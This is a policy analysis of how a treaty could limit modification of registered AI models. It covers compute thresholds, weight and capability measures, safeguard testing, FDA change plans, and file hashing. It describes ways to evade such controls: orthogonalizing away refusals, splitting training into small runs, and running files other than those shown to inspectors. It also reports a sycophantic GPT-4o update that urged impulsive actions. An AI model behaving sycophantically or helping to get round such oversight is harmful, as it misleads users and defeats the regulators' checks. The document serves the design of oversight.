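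Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward a model's training total once it exceeds 15 percent of the original computation. They derive this figure from the smallest general improvement that a developer could reliably detect. A standard measure of general ability is the loss on text the model has not seen, and in data from a 2022 study of training efficiency this loss varied by about 1 percent through chance. A fall of 2 percent is therefore very likely to be real. In the same data, loss falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, so the increase in computation needed for that fall is

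*0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144*

or 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

The table applies these lines to two original models, one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as gpt-oss-120B used, and one that is much larger.

| Line | Original trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Original trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One third (Commission guidelines) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 15 percent (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 7.5 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
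| SB 1047 | Does not apply | 3 × 10^25 |
| Draft agreement | 10^23 | 10^23 |

A threshold set as a share of a model's original training computation allows the most fine-tuning computation for the largest models, which are the most important ones for a freeze to protect. For the larger model in the table, a threshold of one third would allow a thousand times as much computation as the draft agreement does.

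### How much capability a given amount of computation adds

The 15 percent figure assumes that further training improves a model about as efficiently as the original training did, but some kinds of training are far more efficient. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared GPT-4o with o1, a 2024 OpenAI model with additional training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for additional ordinary training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not published the computation figures, and the comparison assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

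Similarly, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, with about a fifth of the computation used for its base model. Both o1 and R1-Zero would have counted as small changes under the one-third line, and o1 would have under the 15 percent line too. The draft agreement's fixed limit would catch a project of o1's relative size on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, since 10 percent of that is 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the draft permits. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their rule may have exceptions, and cite a training method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computation.

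Running a model for longer can also replace training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can reduce the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. A limit on modification would not prevent this gain, because the model itself doesn't change.

A limit also needs rules for what computation to count. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on a billion tokens of its own attempts. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per weight per token, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and training on them takes about 4.2 × 10^20. If a second model of the same size scores every attempt, that adds another 1.4 × 10^20. The total is about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP if only the training counts and 7 × 10^20 if everything does. According to Epoch AI, the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate artificial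 training data, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not, and neither rule covers the computation used to build the models that score attempts.

### Changes too small for any limit on computation

Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to run the model and four to work backward through it and find the gradient. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens, the equivalent of dozens of long books, therefore costs about

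*6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP*

This is about 24,000 times below the draft agreement's limit of 10^23. A 16-chip cluster, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would finish the fine-tuning in less than five minutes at the rate Scher and colleagues use in their estimates. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning is also 500,000 times below the one-third line.

Runs that damage safeguards can be even smaller. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made Guo and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model answer most harmful requests unsafely. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would use 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, about one 40-millionth of the draft's limit.

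Operations without training cost almost nothing. Orthogonalization, for example, needs only the four operations per weight mentioned earlier.

| Change to a 70-billion-weight model | Computation (FLOP) | How far below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 24,000 times |
| Orthogonalizing every weight | at most 2.8 × 10^11 | 360 billion times |
| Averaging two versions | 2.1 × 10^11 | 480 billion times |
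| Steering with a known vector | None before the model runs | No training to count |

Lowering the limit would not solve this, because any limit low enough to catch these edits would also catch a one-word question. Ordinary inference takes two operations per weight for each token, so orthogonalizing the whole model, at four operations per weight, takes as much computation as processing two tokens. Steering adds very little computation to each answer. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, adding a constant at every layer takes 655,360 additions per token, compared with 1.4 × 10^11 operations for the rest of the calculation.

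### Adding up repeated runs

If the draft agreement's limits applied to each run separately, a company could avoid them by splitting a large project into small runs. For example, it could carry out 20 successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on a 16-chip cluster, each taking about six and a half days. None would reach the 10^22 FLOP level that requires approval, but after little more than four months the model would have received 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, nearly twice the amount that the draft prohibits in a single run.

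Pistillo and Villalobos would close this gap by counting fine-tuning that passes 15 percent "in one instance or in the aggregate". Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the January 2025 export rule also added later training to the total, but not data collection and preparation.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes another attempt, which the EU's AI Office proposed in a consultation draft. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Under the draft, anyone whose modification first took a model past that threshold would become its provider, even if the modification was small. For example, adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would make the modifier its provider, although the addition is only 22 percent of the original compute. The rule discourages companies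 from splitting the development of a new model among themselves. It doesn't cover modifications to a model already above 10^25 FLOP, because such a model can't cross the threshold again.

Limits set as a share have a further weakness if the share is measured from the latest version of a model. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to the computation used to make the version it received. Each stays below a limit of one third, but the last version has taken 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, times the original computation. The limit therefore has to count all the computation added to each copy since the registered model, including by previous owners.

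The total should cover all the training that contributed to a particular version of a model, with any shared part counted once. Adding up all the training one company does would be too strict. A company might train ten adapters for ten hospitals, each from the registered weights, and never combine them, so no model would have received more than one adapter's worth of training. If the company later merged the ten, the merged model would have received all of it. Keeping such a total requires records from everyone in the chain of modifications, which is realistic for a custodian but hardly for open models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama on one public site at the end of 2024.

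### Counting and comparing weights

Small amounts of computation can have large effects, but the share of weights changed is also a poor measure. Suppose a rule exempted changes to less than, say, 1 percent of the weights. It would exempt the separate version of the rank-16 adapter described earlier, which adds only 0.39 percent as many weights as its matrix holds, and forbid the merged version, which can change every weight in that matrix.

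Distance avoids that problem by measuring how far the weights have moved in total:

*r = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖*

Here *‖W‖* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *r* is the same whether an adapter is merged or separate, as long as the inspector includes the adapter's contribution in *W′*.

But a small distance can still have a large effect. Orthogonalization removes what a matrix writes in one direction. A matrix with 8,192 rows writes in 8,192 perpendicular directions, and their squared sizes add up to *‖W‖²*. A direction of average strength therefore accounts for 1/8,192 of the total, and removing it gives

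*r = √(1/8,192) ≈ 0.011*

or 1.1 percent. A refusal direction may be stronger or weaker than average, but it is still only one among thousands. Rounding moves the weights further. For the four weights in the earlier example of quantization, the distance between the original and rounded values is 0.036 and the size of the original is 0.440, so *r* is 8.2 percent. By this measure the rounding is more than seven times as large as the projection. Yet Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals with projections, while the 4-bit copies that Kaya tested showed smaller effects in both directions. Kaya's experiment with random changes likewise showed that the pattern of a change matters as well as its size.

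A large distance between two models' weights can also have no effect on behavior. For example, a tiny network might use a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) to turn an input into two intermediate numbers, then output 1 times the first plus 5 times the second. For the input (1, 2), the intermediate numbers are 4 and 7, and the output is 39. If the two rows are swapped, and the 1 and the 5 are swapped too, the intermediate numbers become 7 and 4, and the output is 5×7 + 1×4, which is still 39. All six stored numbers have changed, but the network computes the same output for every input. Someone could reorder a real model's internal units in this way without changing its behavior.

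The distance between a model's original and modified weights is even harder to interpret after later training. Glass and colleagues found that refusals returned even though the edit that had suppressed them was still in the weights.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest running experiments to link measures like these to behavior. A regulator would apply one method, such as LoRA or quantization, at many strengths to several models and record how much each altered copy's capabilities differed from the original's. If strength predicted the difference well, the regulator could limit the strength allowed. Nobody can test every method, so the regulator would start with the most popular ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that adding a skill is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of alteration means different things depending on whether it adds or removes a skill.

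This could work for companies that use standard methods for ordinary purposes. A ban also has to deal with people who choose an unusual method or adjust a familiar one to stay below the limit, and results from typical projects are little help in predicting theirs.

### Measuring a change in capabilities

The alternative is to test the original and altered models and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to do this with a capability profile, which gives a model one level for each of four broad cognitive domains. The test questions carry ratings of how demanding they are, and a model's level depends on how its share of correct answers falls as the questions get harder. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

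*D = Σ |C(original) − C(altered)|*

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| After one modification | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| After another | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The later modification moves the model a further 0.3, and the distances add up to 1.0. Pacchiardi and colleagues choose this formula because distances add up in this way, which suits a rule against repeated small changes. They add up only if successive changes push each capability in the same direction. A modification that reversed the gain in the first domain would bring the model closer to the original.

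The formula counts losses in capability the same way as gains. In the table, 0.3 of the distance comes from a decline in the third domain. A ban on capability gains need not cover declines, so it could count only the increases. The four domains are also too broad to show a narrow but dangerous improvement, for instance in virology, so the ban would need separate tests for the most dangerous skills. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for *D*. They regard the limit as a policy choice that requires data on how much real modifications change *D*.

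### Measuring agreement between answers

Two models can have the same capability profile and still answer differently, if each makes its own mistakes. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

*CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

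A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models. Suppose that both models answer ten questions with four options each, and that each gets eight right. They are both right on seven, each is alone in being right on one, and on the last they choose the same wrong answer. They agree on eight of ten questions, so the observed agreement is 0.8. Two independent models with this accuracy would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, and would make the same mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, since there are three wrong options. The expected agreement is thus 0.653, and

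*CAPA = (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42*

An accuracy score would show no difference between these models.

The example assumes that each model is certain of its answers. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which makes it more informative but harder to interpret. If a model always gives 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the three others, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so the unmodified model scores 0 against itself. A rule that counted any score below, say, 0.9 as a modification would penalize a company that had changed nothing. An inspector should first compare the registered model with itself and use that score as the baseline for judging the altered model.

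CAPA suits a regulator who worries about one subject, because its result depends on the questions chosen. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this a drawback for general-purpose models, since covering all their uses would take a huge collection of tests.

### Why these scores can miss a loss of refusals

Neither measure was designed to show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's capabilities can stay the same while its propensities, and hence its risk, change. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave its design to future work. Propensities can change much more than capabilities do. Orthogonalization suppressed refusals but barely changed knowledge scores, and Kadadekar's compressed model gained in quality while losing most of its refusals.

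Most capability tests contain few requests that a model should refuse, so they reveal little of the difference. Adding harmful questions to a CAPA test would not necessarily help, because Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend rescaling the probabilities of the answer labels to add up to 1, which discards the probability of any other response, including a refusal. The table shows an invented case with a hazardous three-option question.

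| | Refusal | A | B | C | A, B and C after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Altered model | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

The registered model nearly always refuses and the altered one never does, but the rescaled answers are identical.

A measure for safeguards has to let the models answer freely and record how often each gives real help with causing harm. It should test many kinds of harmful request under several sets of standing instructions. It should also include innocent questions, because emergent misalignment shows up mainly in the answers to those, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The people who modify the model should not see the questions beforehand, since they could train it to pass.

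Averaging is a poor way to combine the results. If a model's rate of harmful help rises from 0 to 40 percent for biological weapons and stays at 0 in nine other categories, the average rises by only 4 points. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a distance based only on the largest single difference, but reject it for capabilities because it ignores all the other differences. For safeguards, this distance is better than an average, provided that it counts only changes for the worse.

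Small deteriorations are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the original model helps with 2 percent of harmful requests and the altered one with 3 percent, a 50 percent increase. With 1,000 separate requests to each model, the difference of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the test could easily miss it. With 10,000 requests, the margin falls to about 0.4 points. In practice, a treaty that forbade any weakening of safeguards would cover only weakening that its test was large enough to detect.

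### Combining computation with consequences

Hacker and Holweg try to get the simplicity of a computation limit without its blind spots. They accept that a modest amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior unexpectedly, and therefore reject any exemption based only on the size of the dataset or the number of weights changed. But they also think that comprehensive testing of every modified model would overburden small companies. Their compromise, the compute and consequence scanning test, treats a modification as substantial if

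*computation > 1/3 of the original, or the scan finds a major risk*

Either condition is normally enough. The scan is a structured review of what could go wrong, based on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe they are, how often they would occur and how easy they would be to notice.

Hacker and Holweg's examples show how the scan separates projects that use similar amounts of computation. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would pass, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would not, even though neither involves training. A standing instruction to produce deceptive output would also count as substantial. A maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals might get a worker killed, but they would not count this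 as substantial, because the fault lies in the documents and ordinary liability law already covers it.

The scan works best when the planned modification is recognizably dangerous. It would probably catch orthogonalization used to suppress refusals, which no limit on computation can catch. It is less reliable at catching accidental damage, because training material that looks harmless can still do harm. If the ban is meant to protect safeguards, the scan would have to include testing the altered model before anyone else could use it.

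Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as insubstantial if it improves a model in several respects and worsens it in only one, as long as the improvements matter most for the model's intended purpose. Under that rule, a medical version that made fewer errors and discriminated less, but would now help with biological weapons, might count as insubstantial. The ban should not borrow this part of their proposal, because it would let a company offset a dangerous change with improvements elsewhere.

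Whoever modifies the model is responsible for the scans, but that person needs enough technical knowledge to foresee failures and has an interest in finding none. That is tolerable when the usual consequence is more paperwork, as in the EU. Under a ban, the regulator would have to check the scans or do them itself. If each of the 80,000 modified Llama versions had needed one day of an expert's time, the work would have kept more than 350 experts busy for a year. A custodian with a few registered models might propose several dozen changes in a year, and a regulator could test the model before and after each one.

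## Changes a prohibition may need to allow

A total freeze on changes is simple to write and spares the regulator the work of testing them, but its drawbacks grow over time. The model keeps every flaw that people discover after its registration. Users' requests and standards of acceptable behavior also change, as Afdideh and colleagues describe, and a frozen model can't be updated to match. Chips wear out and need replacing. A total freeze would also make it illegal for evaluators to test what a thief could do with the weights.

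Medical AI is already subject to a partial freeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, says that makers generally lock these models after authorization. The number of devices suggests that a lock is tolerable for a product with one narrow use. But a maker can still develop a better version and apply for authorization again, and a total freeze would prevent that.

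### Repairing a flaw

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and such behavior can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so waiting a month for a regulator's permission to restore it would have left many people using the sycophantic model.

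The episode partly supports a freeze, since a ban on alteration would have stopped the faulty update. It also shows that the quickest repair may need no training, because a custodian can reload weights that inspectors have already recorded. A treaty could allow custodians to do this, or to switch the model off, at any time without prior permission. But an older version may lack later safety fixes, so a custodian could "roll back" to one that refuses less. The treaty should therefore allow custodians to reload only versions on a list kept by the regulator, which would remove any version with a known serious flaw.

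Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help if every version has the flaw. Suppose researchers discover that phrasing requests a certain way gets a model to give real help with a biological weapon, and that the model has had this weakness from the start. A filter may block the phrasings they know about, but a lasting repair may take more safety training. Besides its rollback, OpenAI said it was refining its core training techniques and the model's standing instructions.

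A company that wants a better model would be tempted to exploit an exception for safety repairs, because training a model to reason more carefully about whether a request is harmful might also improve its reasoning about everything else. A cap on computation would limit this. Training a model with a trillion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP would allow such a repair and still be a thousandth of the draft agreement's limit on post-training. The cap would have to apply to the total computation used in all repairs since registration.

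The amount of computation used in a repair is a poor measure of its effect on safeguards, so an independent tester should also compare the repaired model with the registered one. The repair would pass if the flaw had shrunk, no other safeguard had become detectably weaker, and no dangerous capability had detectably improved. Since standard tests can miss remaining problems, the custodian should keep the previous version ready to reload.

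### Altering a model in order to test it

A regulator can hardly find out whether someone could turn a permitted model into a dangerous one without letting evaluators try.

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are published, and nobody can recall it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it therefore fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. The fine-tuned model may have been slightly more capable than other open models in biology, but not substantially so. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the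 weights.

Such a test gives a lower bound on the danger, since another team with better data or more time might get further. Evaluators would need to repeat it as methods improve, even if the registered model did not change.

This exception is risky because it lets someone build the model that the treaty is meant to prevent. A company could also call an ordinary capability project an evaluation, delete the altered weights, and keep the training data and code to use on another model. A permit should specify the copy, the facility, the staff and an end date. It should bar outside users and require the evaluator to delete the altered weights and give the regulator the results and training materials. The same permit could cover steering experiments like the ones in Anthropic's system card. These are easier to undo because the altered behavior ends when the evaluator removes the steering code.

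### Compression, new chips and software fixes

A custodian required to keep every output identical could break that rule just by buying new chips. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips may add in different orders, and a single chip may change its order when it handles a different number of requests at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks next when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

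| Change | Effect on outputs |
|---|---|
| Copying the weights, or compressing the file without loss | None |
| Security patch that doesn't touch the core computation or sampler | None |
| Speculative decoding with an exact check | Same probabilities, apart from rounding |
| New chips or a new arithmetic library | Very small changes in probability, so some answers diverge |
| Correcting an error in the core computation | Intended changes, possibly large |
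| Storing the weights or cache with fewer bits | Changes that can affect refusals |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together, which saves time. The exact version accepts or rejects drafts in a way that preserves the large model's probabilities. Some faster versions accept drafts more loosely, so they would need the same scrutiny as any other change to the outputs.

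There is a clear case for allowing maintenance, because a custodian that could not patch its software would eventually lose the weights to an intruder or be unable to run them. But a "software update" can contain code that steers the model. For changes that should not affect the model's outputs, the custodian could give notice and file the new code. Before moving to new chips, it could run a fixed set of inputs on the old and new systems and compare next-token probabilities, which are more informative than finished answers.

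Quantization needs stricter treatment because it may affect refusals. The custodian should have to register each compressed copy as a separate version and test its safeguards. A correction to the core computation should go through the same process, even if the custodian made it for good reasons.

### Adapting models for medicine, languages and industry

Williams and colleagues argue that companies that build large models probably lack the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt them to every field. Outside developers do much of this work, and a freeze would stop them from fine-tuning protected models. The loss would depend on how far prompting and retrieval can replace fine-tuning.

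Prompting has done surprisingly well in medicine. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used elaborate prompts to get GPT-4 to answer 90.2 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because the two systems started from different models and an exam is a narrow test of medical usefulness.

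Retrieval is a good substitute for fine-tuning when a model mainly lacks facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) found that retrieval consistently beat further training on the same kind of text, for both familiar and new facts. But fine-tuning can still help. In *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer et al., 2024), a study of questions about agriculture, it raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and adding retrieval raised it by a further 5. These studies used models that are now obsolete, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

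The loss may be greater for languages with little training data. Speakers of these languages need the model to handle their grammar and vocabulary in every sentence, and no single retrieved passage supplies that. Including many translated examples in the prompt helps, but the gains level off, as the research on many-shot translation showed.

A ban limited to frontier models would leave people free to fine-tune smaller ones. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) lists uses for fine-tuning such as extracting information from biomedical papers, classifying legal documents and screening a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Small models already do much of this work. Screening for harmful content is itself a safeguard, which is a reason not to extend the ban to every model.

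An exception for useful adaptation of a protected model would be easy to exploit. A "medical" version could include a good deal of virology, and even honest training can accidentally weaken refusals. The exception would be safest if the custodian trained an adapter itself, stored it separately from the registered weights and offered it only to named customers for a stated use. The adapted model would have to pass the same safeguard tests as the registered one, including tests on subjects unrelated to the customer's field. Applicants should also have to show that prompting and retrieval had not met their needs.

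### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Reviewing every adaptation from scratch would be slow. The FDA can approve planned changes to medical AI when it reviews the device. Normally, a maker has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead file a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

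FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes, which should be limited in number and specific enough to test. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining procedure, the tests and the criteria for passing them. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The version reissued in August 2025 still recommends these parts.

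To change the device, the maker checks whether the change is in the plan, follows the protocol and runs the tests. If the device passes, the maker can release the new version and record what it did. If the change isn't in the plan or fails a test, the maker will probably need a new authorization. Selling the changed device without one is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

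Permissible changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another brand of scanner and moving to an updated operating system or cloud service. The device must keep its intended use, and most changes to the plan itself need new approval. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan therefore does not give general permission for a model to learn on its own or for the maker to replace it freely.

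Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, is a recent example. Its maker used a plan to add a second model that also considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The original model remained as a fallback for patients without a lung measurement. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The team, which includes people from the company, had to rule out the new version being worse by 10 percentage points or more, a margin set in the protocol from the outset.

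| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed easily, because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. Both intervals include zero, so the test did not show that the new version was better.

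A margin of this size would be far too wide for safeguards, because a model that helps with 2 percent of dangerous requests could move close to 12 percent. The baseline also has to stay fixed, as with limits on computation. The Fibresolve team compared the new version with the one the FDA had originally authorized. If the margin were instead measured from each predecessor, three updates together could lose almost 30 points.

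### How well the plans have worked

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. The researchers concluded that makers face barriers that nobody has yet identified, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

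Even the number of plans is uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 22 for radiology alone in 2025. The total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in all fields over three years. Poor records may explain part of the gap, since the radiology reviewers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its published summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

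Outsiders often cannot learn what a plan permits. Only 72 percent of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined had public information on all four elements: the changes, the protocol, the risks and how users would hear about updates. The radiology reviewers scored public documentation on an eight-point scale. The average was 5, and some plans scored 0. No public summary described continuous monitoring or the drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain this information, but rival states in a treaty would not accept assurances they could not read.

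Plans also do little about a device that gets worse without anyone changing it. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event. A custodian of a frozen model would have the same problem and would need to repeat its tests on a schedule, even in years when it changed nothing.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

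As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, so nobody has tested these plans on the kind of model that a freeze would protect. In August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. It raises the possibility of using change control plans for such devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks how a device maker should detect another company's changes to the underlying model. A freeze would largely solve that problem, because unannounced updates would no longer affect a hospital product built on a registered model.

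A treaty could adopt the FDA's rules that applicants must describe specific changes, set the tests before training and get new approval after a failure. The FDA's requirement that changes stay within an intended use would not work for general-purpose models, for the same reason that the EU's definition of a substantial modification would not. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's exemption for planned changes does not specify how detailed a plan must be. A treaty would need to specify this, or a plan to "improve helpfulness" could cover almost any training.

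Setting the pass marks is also difficult. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper never explains how a maker should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary and whose behavior may change continuously. Part of the difficulty is that developers often have another language model judge free-form answers, because there are too many for people to read. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no accuracy standard for such judges, and proposes independent clinical evaluation of any change that a judge has selected. Under a treaty, a custodian that trained a model to satisfy a particular judge should likewise have to test it with a different one and have people check a sample.

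The FDA's approach fits better if the plan covers one adapter with a declared use, such as drafting discharge letters for a group of hospitals. The custodian could then retrain the adapter every few months under the same plan, but would still have to test every new version, because repeating a training procedure does not guarantee the same result. When Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained one model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, about one run in five fell below the required performance. Several of the failed models did little better than chance. They also adapted a procedure that had never failed on one task to a related task, where it failed in most runs.

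Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model should publish how often the procedure fails, counting discarded runs. They ran each of 36 procedures 59 times. If all 59 runs of a procedure succeed, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that it fails at most 5 percent of the time, because a procedure with a higher failure rate would pass 59 times in a row with a probability of less than

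*0.95^59 = 0.048*

To show a failure rate of at most 1 percent with the same confidence, a custodian would need 299 successful runs. Even 59 runs would be infeasible for the original training of a frontier model, but not for small changes. For the 10-million-token repair described earlier, 59 runs would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a third of the draft agreement's approval threshold for a single run.

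## Detecting each kind of modification

A custodian permitted to make one repair could secretly make a second change. Whether an inspector would notice depends on the traces the change leaves, which vary with the type of modification.

| Operation | Weights file | Other files, code or settings | Answers to the same input | Chip activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, or an adapter merged in | Changed | Same | Usually differ | Training |
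| Separate adapter, soft prompt or trained cache | Same | Changed | Usually differ | Training |
| Evolution strategies on all weights | Changed | Same | Usually differ | Mostly inference |
| Merging, orthogonalization or knowledge editing | Changed | Same | May differ only on some subjects | Almost none |
| Steering with a calculated vector | Same | Changed | Differ while steering is on | Almost none |
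| Distillation into another model | Same | Same | Same | Training of the student |
| Long prompt written by a customer | Same | Same | Same | Inference |

### Checking stored files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, splits the file into 64-byte blocks and scrambles each one in turn into a running 256-bit value. The value after the last block is the hash. Each step depends on the one before, so changing a single bit anywhere in the file changes about half the bits of the hash. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and if the function is secure, it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

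An inspector who recorded the hash of a weights file at registration can detect any later change to it, even the orthogonalization of one matrix. The hash does not show how large the change is or what it does, so the inspector cannot tell from the hash alone whether someone removed the model's refusals or only converted the file to another format.

A hash of the weights also misses separate adapters, soft prompts and steering code, which sit in other files. To cover these, the inspector can record a manifest that lists the hash of everything the service loads, including the inference program, its settings and the standing instructions. Adding steering code then changes the program's hash, and a new adapter is a file that is not on the list. But a matching hash shows only that the program is the registered one, so somebody has to read the code before registration. The code should also refuse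 vectors that arrive as input or over a network. Otherwise, the custodian could apply a soft prompt without changing any recorded file.

The custodian might still show inspectors the right files and run different ones. Attestation is meant to prevent this. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that protected hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says some chip security features of this kind are already common, but relying on them for a treaty poses unsolved technical problems. One is that a government may not trust the company that supplied the chips.

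Compressed copies need a further check because compression rounds the weights, which changes every hash. A developer's signature on the original weights does not prove that a compressed copy came from them, and a signature on the copy proves only who released it. An inspector can instead repeat the compression and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded compressed models and found that none came with a full record of the software environment used to produce it. For four of them, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After the researchers supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the number format of each matrix, seven of eight files came out identical on ordinary PC processors.

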